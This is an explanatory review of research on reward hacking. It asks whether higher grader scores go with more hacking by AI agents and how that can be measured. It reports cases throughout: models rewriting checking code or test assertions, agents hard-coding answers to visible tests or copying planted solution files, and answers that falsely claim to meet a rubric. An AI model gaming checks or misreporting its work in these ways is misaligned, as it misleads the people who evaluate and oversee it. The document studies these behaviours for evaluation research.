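# Do Higher Grader Scores Accompany More Reward Hacking in AI Work, and How Can It Be Tested?

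## What it means for a score to accompany reward hacking

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use scores to train systems and, after training, to judge whether the systems' work is good enough. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program uses the scores of a system's attempts at a task to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more common. The scores come from automated tests, other AI models acting as judges, or people. None of these measures quality perfectly, and AI systems sometimes raise their scores without doing the work that the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The question of whether high-scoring work contains more reward hacking than low-scoring work can mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

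### A model that rewrites its own test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model two files. One holds an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 3 × 5 + 7 solves the puzzle with numbers 3, 5 and 7 and target 22. The other file holds the code that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can pass the test either by writing a correct expression or by rewriting the checking code to return "True" whatever the expression is.

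A *grader* is whatever scores a piece of work, whether a test suite, an AI judge or a person. (Many papers say "verifier" or "judge".) Its score is called the *proxy score* because it stands in for the quality that somebody wants. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score, or trying to, by means that do not serve the task's intended goal. One instance is a *hack*, and the *hack rate* is the share of runs or outputs that contain one. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, lists known forms such as deleting tests, writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases, and exiting early with a signal of success. An agent can also find the finished solution in its working environment and copy it.

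Because the puzzle is arithmetic, Khalifa and colleagues can recheck the expression against the original numbers, using code that the model cannot tamper with. Few real tasks allow such an exact check. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calls the true reward an "idealization", which researchers approximate with independent tests, expert review or other imperfect instruments. Such an approximation is a *reference score*, meaning a score from a stronger or independent evaluation that played no part in optimising the system. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) takes its reference score from a panel of three leading AI models and treats it as better evidence of quality, but not as ground truth.

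The *proxy-reference gap* is the proxy score minus the reference score for the same work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked the answers up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, a gap of 97 percentage points. A genuine compiler from the same run passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Because honest work can also have a gap, in this case 10 points, a gap alone does not prove a hack.

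An *attempted* hack can fail, and only a *successful* hack raises the proxy score. In the evaluation behind *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, the grading program discards any changes the agent made to the hidden test files and runs its own copies, so an agent that weakens one of those tests has attempted a hack that cannot affect its score. *Incident-Arena* (2026), on agents that repair faults, separately counts suspicious behaviour, strategies aimed at passing the checks instead of making the repair, and those strategies that also earn the award. The choice of count matters because it can determine in advance which scores hacks have. Khalifa and colleagues count a run as a hack when the test passes and the second check fails, so every hack in their data has a passing score by definition. A count of attempts can include both passing and failing runs.

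The line between reward hacking and honest but poor work is also unclear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) counts memorised test answers and edited tests as reward hacking. It has a separate category for a program that solves small inputs correctly but prints 0 for all large ones, because someone might consider that a best effort.

### How a rubric turns into a number

Essays, medical advice and scientific explanations have no test suite, so developers often write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. In Mahmoud and colleagues' scheme, criteria with positive weights describe things an answer should contain, and those with negative weights describe faults. An answer earns points equal to the size of the weight for each desired property it has and each fault it avoids. Dividing these points by the total size of all the weights gives a score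 between 0 and 1.

Suppose a question asks how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres and requests a derivation. Answer A gives the correct time and no derivation. Answer B is the same but adds a sentence claiming that a full derivation supports the result. The grader accepts the claim.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a time of about two seconds | 5 | met | met |
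| Derives the time from the equation of motion | 3 | not met | met (wrongly) |
| States that heavier stones fall faster | −2 | not met | not met |
| Proxy score | | (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7 | (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1.0 |

*OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, describes hacks in which an answer claims to satisfy the rubric but lacks the derivation, and an AI judge can give it a high score. A more careful grader would give answer B the same 0.7 as answer A, which leaves a proxy-reference gap of 0.3.

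### Splitting the score into parts

A simple equation separates what answer B earned from what it did not:

S = Q + E + noise

S is the proxy score, Q is the quality of the work on the same scale, and E is the credit the work gained by hacking. Noise is grading error, in either direction, that is unrelated to hacking. For answer B, Q is 0.7 and E is 0.3. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote seven requested tests but put them in a new file when the rubric required an existing one, and the grader passed the work. That credit counts as noise because the grading was weak, but there isn't enough evidence that the agent exploited the weakness on purpose.

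An earlier version of the equation appears in work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Splitting ξ into E and noise separates hacking from ordinary error.

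Even in this form the equation has a consequence for the main question. Covariance is a measure of how two quantities vary together: it is positive if one tends to be high when the other is high, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If noise is unrelated to hacking, then

Cov(S, E) = Var(E) + Cov(Q, E)

The variance of E is positive whenever some outputs gain more from hacking than others. So if quality and hacking credit are unrelated, higher scores must go with more hacking credit. The link vanishes or reverses only if hacking gains the most credit in poor work and the resulting negative covariance between Q and E cancels or outweighs the variance of E. For example, if quality has twice the standard deviation of hacking credit, a correlation between the two below −0.5 means that lower scores go with more hacking credit.

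Q and E are probably dependent to some degree. When a model rewrites a test so that everything passes, the score becomes 1 regardless of the work's quality, so the credit gained is 1 − Q, which is large for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume for most of their results that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and show that much worse outcomes are possible without that assumption. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption and includes a case where large discrepancies occur with low values of the goal.

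The equation also leaves out failed hacks, because E measures credit and is zero when an attempt fails. Q combines many qualities into one number, and the rubric may not mention all of them. For this reason, Mahmoud and colleagues separate a grader's mistakes about the criteria from gaps in the rubric, which even a flawless grader would miss. Q and S also need a common scale. Wahi points out that a grader that adds the same constant to every score is wrong about each piece of work but still ranks them all correctly.

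An output can contain both good work and a hack. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, deliberately uses tests that contradict the written task. In one run, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the cause of a software bug, wrote a correct fix and confirmed it with its own script. It then ran the official tests and found one with a wrong assertion. It inverted the assertion, which was a hack because its instructions forbade changes to the tests.

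### Five claims in one sentence

"Higher scores go with more hacking" can mean at least five things. The last involves *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly training, search or repeated attempts push towards a higher proxy score.

- **(a) Across outputs.** In a mixed collection of work, high-scoring outputs contain hacks more often than low-scoring ones.
- **(b) Within a task.** Among several outputs on the same task, the higher-scoring ones contain hacks more often.
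- **(c) Across models.** Models with higher average scores have higher hack rates.
- **(d) The effect of a hack.** Hacking gives a piece of work a higher score than it would otherwise have had.
- **(e) The effect of pressure.** Pushing a system harder towards a high score makes it hack more.

A made-up example shows how widely these claims can differ. An agent produces 100 outputs on an easy task and 100 on a hard one. Honest work scores 90 on the easy task and 30 on the hard task. A hack adds 30 points on the hard task, and the agent never hacks on the easy task. It hacks in 10 of the hard outputs under light pressure and in 50 under heavy pressure. Each hack therefore raises a score, which is claim (d), and heavier pressure brings more hacks, which is claim (e).

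Of the 200 outputs from the heavy-pressure condition, the top-scoring half all score 90 and include no hacks, while the bottom half includes 50. Claim (a) is therefore false, but (b) is true because every hacked output on the hard task scores higher than every honest one on that task. The average score over all 200 outputs rises from 61.5 under light pressure to 67.5 under heavy pressure, so someone who compared only the two averages would see scores and hacking rise together. As for (c), a second model that solved the hard task honestly would score higher than this agent and hack less.

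### Association, causation and a diagram

Claims (a), (b) and (c) are about *association*, meaning that two things tend to occur together, for whatever reason. Claims (d) and (e) are about *causation*, meaning that changing one thing and leaving everything else alone would change the other. Two things can be associated when neither affects the other, and a real effect can fail to show up as an association, usually because of a *confounder*, a common cause of both. In the example, task difficulty is the confounder because it lowers scores and also makes hacking more likely.

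A causal diagram records such assumptions as arrows from causes to effects. One for this subject needs five quantities:

- Difficulty → quality. Harder tasks lead to worse work.
- Difficulty → hacking. An agent that cannot find an honest solution has more reason to look for another way to pass.
- Optimisation pressure → quality. Training and repeated attempts also improve honest work.
- Optimisation pressure → hacking. They give a system more chances to find hacks and more reward for keeping them.
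- Quality → hacking. Good work in hand leaves little to gain from a hack.
- Quality → score, and hacking → score. Both raise the number that the grader gives.

Hacking and the score are connected in several ways, and an association in raw data combines them all. The direct effect of hacking on the score tends to make the association positive. Task difficulty tends to make it negative, and if this effect is strong enough, an association that is positive within every task can become negative in the pooled data, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Optimisation pressure can instead create a misleading positive association. If training improves honest work and also encourages attempts at hacking, late outputs will have higher scores and more attempts than early ones, even if every attempt fails.

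The diagram leaves out time and the choice of which work to examine. A low score on one try may lead to a hack on the next, which is reverse causation. Researchers who inspect only passing or top-ranked work introduce selection bias.

### Why people expect opposite answers

One reason to expect higher scores to accompany more reward hacking is that a hack is an attempt to raise a score, so successful hacks should move work up the ranking. If a hack earns a high score, training also makes similar behaviour more likely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the point almost tautological. The system need not understand the grader's weakness. Wahi notes that a procedure that keeps high-scoring outputs can end up with a high concentration of outputs that the grader scored highly by mistake.

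This argument is stronger when optimisation pressure is high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, holds that high proxy scores accompany real quality early in training but become unreliable later, once optimisation has led the model to produce unfamiliar kinds of output. The score can then depend mostly on superficial features that usually accompany good work.

The argument for an inverse link between scores and hacking is that a system that can earn a high score honestly has less to gain from a hack than one that is stuck. Zhao and colleagues argue similarly that, in programming, stronger models are better at working out the design that a set of tests implies, and so depend less on brittle code that fits the tests one at a time. On this view, low scores and frequent hacks are both signs that the task was too hard for the system.

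Greater ability may also lead to more hacking, because finding a flaw in a grader takes skill and a more capable system may find flaws that a weaker one would miss. Gabor and colleagues caution that a falling hack rate on a fixed set of tasks may only mean that the hacking has moved to harder tasks outside the set, since the same tasks become easier for models as they improve.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two arguments address different claims. The argument from purpose concerns how a hack affects a score and how pressure affects a system, so it supports (d) and (e). The argument from need concerns which systems hack and on which tasks, so it bears on (a) and (c). Both arguments can be right. Which one matters more for (a) depends on how concentrated hacking is in poor work compared with how much it raises the score of that work, and this may differ between collections of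 tasks.

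## Measuring reward hacking without using the score

To test whether high-scoring work contains more hacks, researchers need each piece of work's proxy score and some sign of whether it contains a hack. Many signs of hacking depend on the score. When researchers use one of these, part of the association comes from how they defined a hack, and an association can appear even if none of the work contains hacks.

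### How the gap creates its own correlation

A natural measure is the proxy-reference gap, G = S − R, where R is the reference score. But S is part of G, so

Cov(S, G) = Var(S) − Cov(S, R)

This is positive whenever the reference score rises by less than one point, on average, for each extra point of proxy score. Ordinary grading noise alone can cause that.

Suppose that no output contains a hack and that both scores measure only quality, with some error. Then S = Q + e and R = Q + u, where Q is quality and e and u are independent grading errors. (This e is different from E, the hacking credit.) Let Q have a variance of 1 and each error a variance of 0.25.

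- The variance of S is 1.25 and the covariance of S and R is 1, so the covariance of S and G is 0.25.
- The gap is e − u, which has a variance of 0.5.
- The correlation of S with G is 0.25 / √(1.25 × 0.5), or about 0.32.

The first grader happened to overrate many of the outputs at the top of the proxy ranking, and the second grader does not repeat those errors. An output that scores one point above average therefore has an expected gap of 0.2 points even without any hacking. Someone who ranked the same outputs by reference score would find a correlation of −0.32 and might conclude that poor work contains more hacks.

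A partial remedy is available when the grader is an AI judge whose score varies from one call to the next. Researchers can use one call for S and an independent second call for the gap. To see what this removes, split the grader's error into a standing bias b, which is the same every time the judge grades that output, and call noise c, which changes:

S₁ = Q + b + c₁ and S₂ = Q + b + c₂

The covariance of S₁ with the new gap, S₂ − R, is Var(b), the variance of the standing bias. If all of the 0.25 error variance is call noise, the built-in correlation disappears. If 0.15 of that variance is standing bias, a correlation of about 0.19 remains. A test suite that returns the same result every time has no call noise, so running it twice changes nothing. Standing bias is a problem here only if it favours some outputs over others, for example by giving extra credit for length.

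AI judges appear to have both kinds of error. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had AI agents write 135 research papers and used AI judges to check their integrity. Two judges each graded 52 papers four times. GPT-6-Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, compared the benchmark's official GPT-6-Astra verdicts with those of Claude Opus 5.5 on 30 of the papers. GPT-6-Astra passed 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, including 7 that GPT-6-Astra had failed. This imbalance suggests that Claude Opus 5.5 is consistently more lenient. However, it graded 26 of the 30 papers only once, so random variation between calls may explain some of the difference.

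### Tasks where only a hack can pass

*ImpossibleBench* uses tests that contradict the written task, so every pass is a hack and researchers need no reference score to detect it. This design also fixes the association between score and hacking in advance, because every failing run counts as clean, even if the agent edited the tests. Adding ordinary tasks weakens the association by an amount that depends on the mix of tasks, which the researchers choose. Researchers can use the benchmark to compare how often different models hack, or to measure how a warning changes their behaviour, but not to determine whether high-scoring work in general contains more hacks.

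Another approach is to plant a shortcut and record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) adds a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. A note in the folder explains what the files are for. Monitoring software logs every read or write as it happens, so it records a hack even if the agent opens the solution and still fails the task. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened planted files in 30 of 87 runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 14 of 88.

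Because the log does not depend on the score, it builds in no correlation by definition. It still has limits:

- An agent that cheats in some other way counts as clean. Roth and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a lower bound. If the unrecorded hacks succeed, the high-scoring "clean" runs include hacks, and the measured association is too low.
- The researchers decide how useful the shortcut is. A complete solution probably raises scores more than most flaws that agents find for themselves, so the size of the association may not carry over to other settings.
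- Opening a file can be less than deception. In one run with no warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them.

The kind of hack tested also affects which models look worst. Roth and colleagues ran four models on their own benchmark, on *ImpossibleBench* and on Gabor and colleagues' *EvilGenie*. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks and at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* tasks. GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the planted files and least often on the impossible tasks. A hack rate from any one of these benchmarks therefore measures one kind of hack, not a general tendency to hack.

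### Held-out tests and judges that read the run

Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, provide a reference score. They catch solutions that work only on the visible tests but miss hacks that produce good answers. For example, an agent that copies a leaked reference solution can pass both sets of tests, leaving no gap between the two scores. Flagging every run with a gap above some threshold also builds in a correlation with the visible score, because the gap is calculated from that score.

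Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, combine held-out tests, planted shortcuts and AI judges. They ask agents to build models that predict a target from a table of data. The agent sees its score on a public test set, and the researchers later compute the same score on a held-out set where the shortcut does not work. There are three tasks:

- **Entity overlap.** Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training and public test data. About 40% of the variation in the target comes from the features, 40% from an offset particular to each entity, and 20% from noise. An honest model can explain at most the first 40%. An agent that looks up the entity's earlier targets can explain up to 80%, but only for entities it has already seen.
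- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test row has four near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target, so the agent can copy the answer. The held-out rows have no such copies.
- **No signal.** The features are random and the labels are coin flips. No honest method can expect more than 50% accuracy on new data, and the right response is to report that there is nothing to find.

Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, examined runs by seven agents. On average, they judged that 57.1% of the runs contained a hack. The rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for the task with no signal.

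The gaps were much larger in the runs the judges labelled as hacks. On the first two tasks, prediction error rose from the public to the held-out data by a median of 1.005 for hacked runs and 0.012 for the others. On the third task, accuracy fell by a median of 25 percentage points for hacked runs and half a point for the others. But the judges had seen the held-out scores and had been instructed to count a large gap as reward hacking even if the submitted code was clean. Prasad and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a check that the labels are coherent, not as independent validation. Even among runs the judges cleared, about 70% did at least slightly worse on the held-out data.

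The measured hack rate can depend heavily on the judge. On the task with no signal, the Claude judge found hacks in 11.7% of runs and the GPT judge in 21.0%. They agreed on 86.4% of runs, but two judges flagging runs at random at those rates would agree on about 72%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was only 0.52, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 on the other two tasks.

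Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different thresholds for noise. The smallest version of the task has 20 public test rows, so the accuracy of random guesses has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An agent that tries many models and keeps the best will often score well above 50% by luck. Whether a judge calls this reward hacking or ordinary overfitting depends on that judge's threshold.

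Agreement between judges does not prove that they are right. In an audit of 31 runs, each judge matched the human label in 19 of the 25 cases with clear labels. The researchers chose the runs mainly from difficult cases, so this result does not measure the judges' overall accuracy.

Researchers can hide both the proxy score and the reference score from a judge that reads the record of a run, so that it must find evidence of a hack in the agent's actions. This avoids a built-in correlation between the scores and the judge's verdicts, but it may make some hacks harder to recognise, particularly when the main evidence is an implausibly good result.

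### When the score already includes a penalty

Some rubrics check for dishonest work. A hack that the grader misses can still raise the score, but a detected hack lowers it, which makes the association between scores and hacking more negative.

Suppose a false claim of completed work gains 10 points if the grader accepts it and loses 30 points if an integrity check catches it. If the check catches one such claim in four, the average effect on the score is zero. If it catches a larger share, the average effect is negative. The same behaviour can therefore raise or lower an agent's score, depending on how often the check catches it and how large the penalty is.

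*Into the Unknown* has a strong form of this penalty. Lee and colleagues worked with scientists, most of them from United States national laboratories, who each suggested a follow-up to one of their papers and set conditions for success. Nine agents attempted 15 follow-ups each, producing papers, code and logs. An AI judge then checked three gates:

1. **Integrity.** The work must be free of fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, the numbers in the paper must match the logs.
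2. **Completeness.** The submission must include all the required files and records.
3. **Sufficiency.** The work must meet the scientist's conditions for success.

Of the 135 papers, 21 passed the integrity gate, one passed the completeness gate and none passed the sufficiency gate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe the gates as sequential and count 450 of the judge's 540 overall verdicts as integrity failures, 86 as incomplete work and 4 as work below the scientist's bar. Lee and colleagues also calculate results for each gate separately, so a paper that fails the integrity gate still has results for the other two. A valid paper must pass all three.

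If researchers used the overall verdict as the proxy score and an integrity failure as the sign of a hack, the association would have to be negative, because no paper with a detected failure can be valid. It is better to compare the integrity results with the share of scientific and completeness criteria that the paper meets. An integrity failure does not directly lower that share, but a single judge still grades both parts, and its grading of one may influence its grading of the other.

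An integrity failure is also not the same as a hack. Lee and colleagues found a mismatch between the paper and its code in 90 submissions and numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, but hard-coded results presented as computed ones in only 2. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe one paper that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another that reports ten repetitions when the agent ran nine.

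Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked numerical claims in 18 submissions by hand. Of the 53 claims without proper support, 47 used a number from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. Such errors may be careless or may be deliberate attempts to make the work look better, and it is often impossible to tell which from the files alone. The 114 papers that failed the integrity gate therefore can't all be counted as cases of reward hacking.

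### Counting attempts or successes

The association between hacking and score can reverse depending on whether failed hacks are counted. In a made-up example, an agent makes 100 runs and attempts a hack in 20 of them, succeeding in eight. Half of the 80 honest runs pass. If every attempt counts as a hack, hacking runs pass less often than honest runs (40% versus 50%). If only successful hacks count, all the hacking runs pass, compared with about 43% of the other runs.

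| | Honest | Failed hack | Successful hack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing runs | 40 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Failing runs | 40 | 12 | 0 | 52 |

Hacking is associated with lower scores if every attempt counts, since 23% of failing runs and 17% of passing runs contain one. Counting only successful hacks reverses the association, because the rate stays at 17% in passing runs but drops to zero in failing runs.

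Researchers can count attempted hacks to see when a system tries to cheat, and successful hacks to see how much of the high-scoring work got its score through a hack. To find out whether trying to cheat raises the score on average, they also have to compare the scores from all attempts, including the failures, with what the same system would have scored honestly. Including only successful hacks would bias the comparison, because those are already selected for having raised the score.

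The *BAITBENCH* judges assess only the solution that the agent finally submits, so they don't count hacks that it tries and then abandons. On the task with no signal, agents often read the public test labels and used them to compare candidate models, against their instructions. The judges were told not to call this reward hacking if the final solution did not incorporate the leaked labels and scored near chance on the held-out data. Counting all attempts would have given a higher total and included more runs with unremarkable scores.

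### What detection errors do to the comparison

No detector is perfect. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real hacks that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean work that it clears. If a fraction p of the work contains hacks, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 flags

0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)

Suppose the true hack rate is 10% in low-scoring work and 15% in high-scoring work, and a detector catches 80% of hacks but also flags 5% of honest work. In the low-scoring group, it flags 8% of the work correctly and 4.5% wrongly, for a total of 12.5%. In the high-scoring group, it flags 12% correctly and 4.25% wrongly, for a total of 16.25%. Both totals are higher than the true rates, but the difference between the groups has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 3.75. If researchers know the detector's error rates, they can recover the true rates by subtracting 0.05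 from each total and dividing by 0.75, the difference between 80% and 5%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured such errors in an AI verifier that checked for unsupported numbers, not hacks. They gave it each claim and the three best-matching entries from the agent's files. It accepted 95% of the supported claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, so its sensitivity to unsupported claims was about 64%. All 19 used real numbers from the wrong source, which is a more plausible error than a number with no source in the files. The verifier accepted none of the 6 claims of that second kind.

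A similar pattern in hack detection would be more damaging than random error. A successful hack has already got past one grader, and a detector with similar weaknesses may miss it too. If the true rates are again 10% in low-scoring work and 15% in high-scoring work, but the detector finds 80% of the hacks in the first group and only 50% in the second, it flags 12.5% of the low-scoring work and 11.75% of the high-scoring work. The high-scoring work then appears to contain fewer hacks, although it contains more. With these numbers, the order reverses when the detector finds fewer than 55% of the hacks in high-scoring work. The correction for uniform error cannot fix this, because it applies the same error rates to both groups.

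*OPD Before RL* shows that a grader can easily miss successful hacks. At one stage of training, the judge gave 4,096 answers a mean score of 0.830. The researchers used keywords to find 3,082 answers that claimed to be correct or to meet the rubric. The same judge model then regraded these answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for such claims alone. After a further check of the quotations, the mean score for all 4,096 answers fell to 0.404. This judge would have missed many of the highest-scoring empty claims if it had been used to detect hacks with its original instructions.

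Detection can also depend on how openly an agent describes what it did. Prasad and colleagues compared matched runs with and without a warning against invalid shortcuts. In the 238 pairs where the agent hacked both times, it openly questioned the validity of its method in 9.7% of runs without the warning and 26.5% of runs with it. A detector that relied on such remarks would find more hacks in the runs with the warning, even though the agent hacked in both.

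### When scores reach the ceiling

Measuring an association also requires scores that vary. A rubric score usually has a maximum, and once honest and hacked answers both reach it, the score no longer separates them. In the training run from *OPD Before RL*, the system wrote a group of eight answers to each question, and in 41.2% of the groups all eight received full credit. Comparing answers within such a group can't show whether higher scores accompany more hacking, whatever hacks it contains. If researchers drop these groups, they may lose the questions on which the hack works most reliably.

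A maximum score of 1 also limits how much a hack can raise the score. If a false claim would normally add 0.3, it adds the full 0.3 to an answer that deserves 0.5, but only 0.05 to one that deserves 0.95. Hacks in good work therefore seem to matter less, even if the grader is equally vulnerable to them.

Scores can also cluster at the lowest value. No paper in *Into the Unknown* passed the sufficiency gate, so we cannot use the pass-or-fail result to tell whether better work was more or less honest. The share of individual criteria that each paper met is a more useful score because it varies much more.

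When a model hacks in nearly all of its runs or nearly none, those runs also can't show whether its hacked work scores higher than its honest work. On the entity-overlap task in *BAITBENCH*, one judge found hacks in 59 of Claude Opus 4.6's 60 runs and the other found them in all 60. On the near-duplicate task, neither judge found any in Kimi K2.5's 60 runs.

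## Task difficulty as a confounder

Task difficulty is a confounder when a researcher pools work from many tasks, so comparing hacking rates in high-scoring and low-scoring work can give the wrong answer even if the researcher counts every hack correctly. The size of the error depends on how much more often AI systems hack on hard tasks and how unevenly those tasks are split between the two groups.

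### A worked example

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones, and a researcher divides them into high-scoring and low-scoring work.

| Tasks | High-scoring outputs | Hacks among them | Low-scoring outputs | Hacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Hard | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 18 (18%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

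On easy tasks, 10% of high-scoring outputs contain hacks, compared with 5% of low-scoring ones. On hard tasks, the rates are 50% and 30%. But in the pooled data, high-scoring outputs contain hacks less often than low-scoring ones, at 18% compared with 25%. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because 80 of the 100 high-scoring outputs come from easy tasks, where hacks are rare, while 80 of the 100 low-scoring outputs come from hard tasks, where hacks are common.

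The pooled link disappears if the low-scoring outputs on hard tasks contain 17 hacks instead of 24, because both pooled rates are then exactly 18%. But the gap on hard tasks widens to 50% against about 21%. A researcher who finds no link in pooled data therefore can't conclude that there is none within tasks.

To remove the effect of difficulty, the researcher can compare high-scoring and low-scoring work at each level of difficulty and then average the differences:

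adjusted difference = Σ w_d × (H_d − L_d)

H_d and L_d are the hack rates in high-scoring and low-scoring work at difficulty d, and w_d is the share of all outputs at that difficulty. In the example, half the outputs are easy and half are hard, so the adjusted difference is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20, or +12.5 percentage points, compared with a raw difference of −7 points.

The remaining 19.5 points come from the mix of tasks. Hard tasks make up 80% of the low-scoring group and 20% of the high-scoring group, a difference of 60 percentage points. Averaging the two groups' hack rates gives 40% for hard tasks and 7.5% for easy ones, a difference of 32.5 points, and 0.6 times 32.5 is 19.5. The mix of tasks can't shift the comparison by more than the difference in hack rates between hard and easy tasks, because the groups' shares of hard tasks can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. If hard tasks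 raise the hack rate by only two points, the mix can shift the comparison by at most two points.

The weights depend on what the researcher wants to know. For a company whose work is 90% easy tasks and 10% hard ones, the adjusted difference becomes 6.5 points, even though the agent hasn't changed.

Two classes of difficulty are also crude, because some hard tasks are harder than others and difficulty can still confound the comparison within the hard class. A within-task comparison avoids this by treating every task as its own class. Researchers who use broader classes should not base them on the scores under study, because a hard task that an agent often hacks successfully will have a high average score and look easy.

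### Evidence that harder tasks bring more hacking

The reversal requires more hacking on hard tasks. The most direct way to test this is to make a task harder and leave the opportunities for hacking alone. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with three puzzles:

- **Wordle.** The agent must find a five-letter word, with between six guesses (easiest) and two (hardest).
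- **Tower of Hanoi.** The agent must move a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The stack has between three disks and seven.
- **15-Puzzle.** The agent must slide numbered tiles back into order after between 5 and 50 random moves.

In each game, the agent could browse a set of files that included the solution and the game's program, which contained a bug. In Wordle, for example, if a guess is too short, the program fills in the missing letters from the secret word. Software recorded whether the agent opened the solution or used the bug. Five models each played ten games at each of five difficulty levels in each puzzle, for a total of 750 games. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose steadily with difficulty.

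A hack rate based on ten games is imprecise, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the evidence comes from the pattern repeating across models and puzzles. Because the researchers set the difficulty themselves, they can attribute the pattern to difficulty more confidently than if they had compared unrelated tasks. But making a puzzle harder can also make the hack more useful. Solving the Tower of Hanoi without the hack takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, so the bug that lets an agent ignore disk sizes saves far more moves in the larger version.

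The same testbed offers some evidence on the other half of the paradox, the link between hacking and scores within a task. Roth, Samanta and colleagues compared win rates in games with and without a hack. Agents that read the solution file consistently won more often. Bugs gave a clear advantage in some games and a weak or inconsistent one in others, partly because some models found a bug without working out how to win with it. The agents chose when to hack, so the comparison isn't an experiment. They may have hacked mostly in games they were likely to lose.

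*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) has standard and hard versions of tasks for agents that use tools. The hard versions have 2 to 10 times as much data, add misleading material and tighten the limits on time and memory, but offer the same ways to hack. None of the 13 models tested hacked less on the hard versions, and the increase was larger for models that hacked more on the standard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's hacking rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to be statistically significant on its own. For a model like this, difficulty could hide a within-task difference in hacking rate of at most about two percentage points. The hard versions also include extra hidden checks, so the effort needed to complete the task honestly is not quite the only difference between versions.

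In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues found less hacking on larger datasets and suggest that more data makes an honest pattern easier to find. Part of the drop may also occur because their judges treated the gap between public and held-out scores as evidence of hacking, and small test sets more often produce large gaps by chance.

Evidence from realistic tasks is less direct. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth and colleagues classified 89 command-line tasks by how long models took to solve them when the instructions explicitly forbade reading the planted files. Models solved 40 tasks in five minutes or less on average and 27 in 5 to 15 minutes. The other 22 either took longer or were not solved by any model. In separate runs with only a general warning against unintended solutions, agents tended to hack more on the harder tasks.

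Solving time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Some slow tasks involve compiling large programs or training models, which takes time even when the agent knows what to do. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to come across the planted folder, although half of the first hacks occurred in the first quarter of a run. The average over five models also depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accounted for 52 of the 113 runs that contained hacks.

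Difficulty may lead to hacking partly through failures during a run, since *Breaking Bad* (2026) finds that a model's internal signs that a task is going badly grow stronger before a hack. It can also do so from the start, if an agent judges that an honest solution is unlikely.

The difficulty that matters is how hard honest work is compared with hacking. In a separate Wordle experiment, Roth, Samanta and colleagues varied how hard the solution file was to reach, from giving its location in the instructions to encrypting it and burying it among decoys. The hack rate fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked every time when told where the file was and never when they had to look for it. If designers protect hard tasks better, those tasks may contain fewer hacks than easy ones. Pooling easy and hard tasks would then exaggerate the link between high scores and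 hacking instead of hiding it.

### Hard tasks and defective tasks

A task can have a low pass rate because it is hard or because its tests are wrong. An honest solution to a hard task earns a high score if the agent can find one, but when the tests are wrong, even a correct solution may fail, so a large share of the passing work may contain hacks.

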